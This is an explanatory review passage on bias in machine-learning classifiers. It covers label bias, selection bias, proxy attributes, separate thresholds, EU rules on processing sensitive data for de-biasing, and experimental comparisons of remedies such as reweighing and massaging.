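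They found a milder version of this in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at an American university. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They trained one model on these labels in the ordinary way and another under a fairness constraint. The constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other attributes resembled the men's.

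Lipton and colleagues prefer to use gender openly, by ranking men and women separately and setting a different threshold for each group. They prove that for any pair of acceptance rates, this is at least as accurate as a model that does not use gender. It also never rejects a woman while accepting another woman whom the model ranks lower. On the admissions data, it raised women's acceptance rate to match men's, with accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the constrained model, which could raise women's rate to only 77.6 per cent of men's.

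Calders and Žliobaitė also object to separate thresholds in their admissions example. Here the thresholds would favour the disadvantaged group rather than work against women, but two applicants who differ only in gender can still get different decisions. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some people may see this as discrimination too.

Part of the disagreement is about what a correction should achieve. In the hair-length simulation, past hiring depended only on experience, so *β* is zero and the method in the salary example would change nothing. It would not penalise women with short hair, but it would leave women's hiring rate at about a quarter of men's. The criticism is strongest against methods that make acceptance rates more equal, and weaker against those that only remove the direct effect of the sensitive attribute.

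### What European law allows

Both proposals require somebody to hold the sensitive data, which European law restricts. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives an example that draws on a real audit in the Netherlands. A government agency looks for fraud among students who receive grants, using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. To find out whether these attributes are proxies for ethnicity, it needs to know the students' ethnicity. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids the use of such data, and the main exception, explicit consent, is often unavailable. The ban does not cover gender and age, which are not among the GDPR's special categories of data.

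Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception that let providers (those who develop a system or have it developed) process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It covered only "high-risk" systems, such as many used in recruitment and education. Van Bekkum mentions a Dutch dating app whose developer fell outside the exception, although the national authorities had told the developer to remove bias from the app's algorithm.

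The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the rule to a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and AI systems and models that are not high-risk, so the dating app's developer could rely on it by meeting the conditions. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the sensitive data and their re-use, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

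Article 4a gives the newly covered organisations permission but does not require them to look for bias. Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the same regulation postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The new article fits Žliobaitė and Custers's proposal fairly well, since a company can use ethnicity to correct a model and then delete the data. Separate thresholds for ethnic groups would be much harder to reconcile with the article, because the company would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model.

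## How later research has cited and tested the chapter

Žliobaitė's 2015 survey of discrimination measures cites the chapter, alongside a law article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, for the claim that well-meant computing can discriminate. Later experimental studies of the problem tend to credit other work for the point that deleting a sensitive attribute does not prevent discrimination when proxies for it remain. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, credit Barocas and Selbst, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, and a 2008 paper by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, credit only the 2008 paper, although Calders co-wrote the chapter. That seems fair, since the 2008 paper is several years older. Neither group cites the chapter, but both test faults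 it describes.

### Calculating the effect of a skewed sample

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, supply the equations that the chapter lacks. They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe directly and treat the data as a distorted copy of it. In their account, a good model predicts accurately in the fair world, even if it fits the data badly.

In their version of selection bias, some people go missing from the data, and the chance of this depends only on a person's group and true label. This leads to a simple formula about odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. For people in the same group with the same attributes,

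*odds in the data* = *true odds* × P(kept | positive) / P(kept | negative)

where P(kept | positive) is the chance that a person with the positive label ends up in the data.

The formula fits the invented numbers in the drink-driving example. Police tested 25 of the 100 drunk women over 40 (25 per cent) and 25 of the 9,900 sober ones (about 0.25 per cent), a ratio of 99. The true odds that a woman over 40 is drunk are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 99 gives odds of 1 to 1 in the data, which is the misleading 50 per cent rate the model learned. Police stopped the young men at random, so the ratio for them is one and their rate in the data is about right.

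An analyst who knew the factor could correct the error by dividing the odds for women over 40 by 99. This has the same effect as classifying a young man as probably drunk when the model's estimate passes 50 per cent, but a woman over 40 only when it passes 99 per cent. Favier and colleagues point out that corrections of this kind are always equivalent to setting separate thresholds for each group. The separate thresholds that Calders and Žliobaitė objected to in their admissions example preserved an old prejudice, whereas these would cancel a mistake in the data.

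Finding the factor is the hard part, because the police table doesn't contain it and Favier and colleagues show that many different selection processes could have produced the same data. Testing a random sample of women over 40 would help. The formula would also fail if officers had preferred, for example, drivers of old cars, because selection would then depend on a recorded attribute as well as on the driver's group and drunkenness.

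Favier and colleagues suggest that selection bias may have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used a model to choose which recipients to audit, and thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. The model disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality. Its training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were more willing to report a foreigner than a Dutch neighbour for the same offence, the data would have exaggerated fraud among foreigners, much as the police data exaggerated drunkenness among women over 40.

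### Why equal acceptance rates can be the wrong target

Favier and colleagues prove that eliminating the demographic parity gap, as many remedies are designed to do, can be a mistake when the data has selection bias. Even the correct model may show a gap on such data.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women borrow from a bank, and income predicts repayment equally well for both groups. The bank has lost four in five of its files on women who repaid, but has all its other files.

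| | Men | All women | Women with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, repaid | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| High income, defaulted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Low income, repaid | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Low income, defaulted | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The sensible rule, lending to people with high incomes, accepts half of all men and half of all women. But in the bank's records it accepts 50 of 100 men and only 18 of 60 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. To close that gap by accepting more women, the bank would have to add 12 with low incomes. Applied to everyone, that policy would accept about 64 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, and most of the extra loans would go bad.

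The proof concerns average predicted probabilities, which on these files are 50 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women. It applies when favourable cases are more likely than unfavourable ones to go missing in one group but not in the other. More data of the same kind won't remove the gap unless the attributes are unrelated to the label.

Label bias doesn't cause this problem. Flipping labels leaves the same people in the data with the same attributes, so a given model accepts the same share of each group whether the labels are right or wrong. If the groups truly deserve the favourable outcome equally often, closing the gap between those shares brings the model closer to the truth. Favier and colleagues use this to explain the results of a 2019 simulation by Michael Wick and colleagues, in which fairness constraints worked well against label bias but mostly failed against selection bias.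 The one constrained model that worked well under selection bias used a gap measured on a separate, representative sample without labels. A bank in this position might therefore need only a representative list of applicants, without knowing who would repay.

### What the data can reveal about the fault

Li and colleagues argued that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. Favier and colleagues show that an analyst who makes assumptions about the fair world can rule out some explanations, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument.

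They give an example with 63 men and 37 women. Nobody with only a bachelor's degree has the favourable label. 75 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women with a master's degree have it, as do all of the men and 67 per cent of the women with a doctorate.

One could assume that people with the same degree deserve the same chance, whatever their gender, which is close to the chapter's own definition of non-discrimination. Label bias is then a possible explanation, because the women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every level, as it would be if somebody had flipped a third of the women's favourable labels at random.

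Another assumption is that men and women deserve the favourable label equally often overall. Under this assumption, random flipping can't explain the table. The men's labels follow their degrees too closely for any to have been flipped, so their true rate must be 71 per cent, but the women's records show that their true rate can be at most 41 per cent. The analyst has to look for another cause or give up the assumption.

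The example also shows how deleting gender from the data can help. If a third of the women's favourable labels are flipped, a model that uses gender learns that women with a master's degree have a 50 per cent chance of a favourable label, when the true figure is 75. A model without gender learns 70 per cent for everyone with that degree. Favier and colleagues therefore think deletion could be a workable remedy in cases like this, though they acknowledge the usual objection that other attributes can act as proxies for gender.

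### Damaging real data on purpose

These results depend on assumptions that real data may not satisfy. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted seven real datasets and measured the effects. They withheld the sensitive attribute from every model, so the experiment also tests fairness through unawareness.

In some runs they changed favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, and in others they removed members of that group at random. They altered only the training data and left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of deserving cases that the model accepts. They also measured the strength of the proxies by training a model to guess each person's group from the other attributes. They scored this model on a scale where 0.5 means it does no better than chance and 1 means it ranks every member of one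 group above every member of the other.

The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points for four of the datasets:

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | No damage | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 9 | 21 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 6 |
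| Employment, ethnic minorities | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

The income data, known as Adult, come from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. With the original labels, the model correctly identified 61 per cent of high-earning men and 53 per cent of high-earning women. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of the women's favourable labels, the figure for women fell to 40 per cent, and when they flipped all of them, it fell to 5 per cent. The figure for men hardly changed. The models had no gender column, so the difference must have come through the other attributes. This is good evidence for the chapter's claim that deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough when labels are wrong and other attributes are strong proxies for it.

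Where the proxies were weak, the gap grew much less. In the Folktables employment data, flipping every favourable label in the minority group raised it only from 5 to 9 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. But the model correctly identified only 66 per cent of employed people from minorities, down from 79, and 75 per cent of employed White people, down from 83. Both groups were affected because the proxies were too weak for the model to distinguish well between them.

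The effect was starker in the data on reoffending. With all the labels flipped, the model correctly cleared only 7 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68, and 22 per cent of the White ones, down from 85. The gap between the two groups shrank slightly, from 17 percentage points to 15, so someone who looked only at the gap would have missed that the model had become almost useless to both.

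Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies one at a time. In the income data, flipping labels had less effect on the gap as the remaining attributes revealed less about gender. This supports the chapter's explanation of why deleting the sensitive attribute fails, but the reoffending results show that a smaller gap may not mean better decisions.

### Missing people and missing kinds of people

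Removing people from the data had surprisingly little effect. Taking out 80 per cent of the women in the income data left the gap at 9 points. Taking out all of them raised it to 21, but in most of the other datasets even complete removal made little difference. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation, the form of selection bias in which a group has too few cases, whatever their outcomes. They caution that this is no excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using what is available for testing a model first.

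This finding has little bearing on the chapter's police example, because Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, so deserving and undeserving cases were equally likely to go missing. In the formula from Favier and colleagues, the factor is then one, which leaves the odds unchanged, whereas the police sample had a factor of 99.

Legast and colleagues separate the two situations. They used records of 649 students on a Portuguese course and more than 14,000 records from two Open University courses. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because men did slightly worse than women, but the pass rates differed by less than six percentage points. They treated these data as representing a fair world, trained models on deliberately damaged copies, and tested the models on the originals.

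To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from the men's grades, added some random noise and applied the pass mark again. If grades ran from 0 to 20, for example, a penalty at a fifth of its maximum would cost each man two points, and a man with 11 would fail a course with a pass mark of 10. They also created selection bias in three ways:

- Random selection removed men regardless of their grades.
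- Self-selection removed men with low grades more often, as when weaker candidates from one group decide not to apply.
- Malicious selection removed men who passed and women who failed.

Malicious selection is the closest to the police example, in which most of the women missing from the data were sober, but it skews the data for both groups instead of just one.

Label bias seriously harmed accuracy and fairness. On the social science course, where men were under 12 per cent of students, overall accuracy barely fell, and the harm appeared only in measures that compared the groups. Random selection had almost no effect beyond that of a smaller dataset, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues.

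The other kinds of selection bias did less harm than the police example might suggest. On the large datasets, self-selection did little harm to the models, and malicious selection did little until it became extreme, because other attributes, such as how often a student logged in, predicted the results well. When Legast and colleagues cut the Open University attributes from 17 to 9, removing the most informative, the models relied more on gender and became significantly less fair.

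A skewed sample matters most when the data also lack the attributes that would predict the outcome, which connects two of the chapter's scenarios that Calders and Žliobaitė kept apart. The police had this problem too, since age, gender and type of car are weak predictors of whether someone has been drinking. If the police had a breath sample from every driver, the skew would hardly matter.

Neither set of experiments covers the whole chapter. Ceccon and colleagues leave omitted variables, such as driving style in the insurer example, for future work. They do the same with changes over time that differ between groups, a problem similar to the bank's outdated income data.

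### Different faults need different remedies

Legast and colleagues also tried eight remedies, including two that Kamiran and Calders had developed. One of these, massaging, changes some of the training labels. The other, reweighing, leaves the labels alone and gives some records more weight, so that the favourable label becomes equally common in each group. The results for four remedies were as follows:

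| Remedy | Label bias | Self-selection and malicious selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could reduce accuracy when the bias was strong | Worked very well |
| Massaging | Narrowed the gaps, with moderate gains in accuracy at best | Did harm, often by favouring men |
| Deleting gender | Usually helped, but reduced accuracy when men were most of the data | Worked well |
| Changing the model's least certain predictions to equalise acceptance rates | Worked best against moderate and strong bias | Did harm |

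The example of the bank that lost files helps explain the pattern. Only 8 of the 18 high-income women on file repaid, so an ordinary model that uses gender will reject all women. Reweighing gives more weight to the women who repaid, and the estimated chance of repayment becomes 71 per cent for both high-income men and high-income women. The true figure is 80 per cent, but the model now makes the right decisions. Massaging would instead relabel some women who defaulted as having repaid, which adds errors to the data because their original labels were correct.

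The evidence on reweighing is somewhat inconsistent. Favier and colleagues found that it performed worse against selection bias than their theory predicted in an experiment on artificial data. They guessed that weights might have little effect on their type of model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. But Legast and colleagues also used random forests for their main results, so the cause may lie in the data.

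Legast and colleagues explain that deleting gender worked in their study because gender had almost nothing to do with the results in the original data. They expect deletion to work less well where other attributes correlate more strongly with gender. Ceccon and colleagues tested such cases and found that models without the sensitive attribute still produced large gaps. Both studies fit Calders and Žliobaitė's condition that deletion fails when proxies for the sensitive attribute remain.

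### Does fairness cost accuracy?

According to the chapter, removing an outdated link between gender and income could make a model both fairer and more accurate. Many researchers, however, accept that making a model fairer will make it less accurate. Much of the disagreement is about which labels to count as correct. In the board-post example, the same model scored badly when judged against employers' past decisions and perfectly when judged against applicants' qualifications.

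To measure both kinds of accuracy, researchers need data with two sets of labels, one fair and one biased. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) uses such a dataset, built from records of high school students. The fair label was whether the student had passed an exam. For the biased label, Lenders and Calders gave people descriptions of the students and asked them to estimate how well each had done. Some remedies that looked good in the usual tests did less well at predicting who had passed. Legast and colleagues generated bias with a formula, which let them vary its type and strength, but the guesses that Lenders and Calders collected more closely resemble the prejudice in real records.

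Legast and colleagues found the same problem in data from the Open University's science and technology course. When they tested remedies for label bias on biased labels, massaging and deletion seemed to perform well, while two methods that changed uncertain predictions seemed to perform poorly. On the fair labels, massaging and deletion lost a great deal of accuracy, and the other two methods performed best. A company that checked remedies against its own old records could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

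Several remedies improved both fairness and accuracy when the researchers used fair labels, so they conclude that no trade-off exists in that setting. But they chose data in which men and women had almost equal results, so equal acceptance rates were already close to the truth. If two groups really differ in how often they repay loans, forcing equal acceptance rates can reduce accuracy even on perfect labels.
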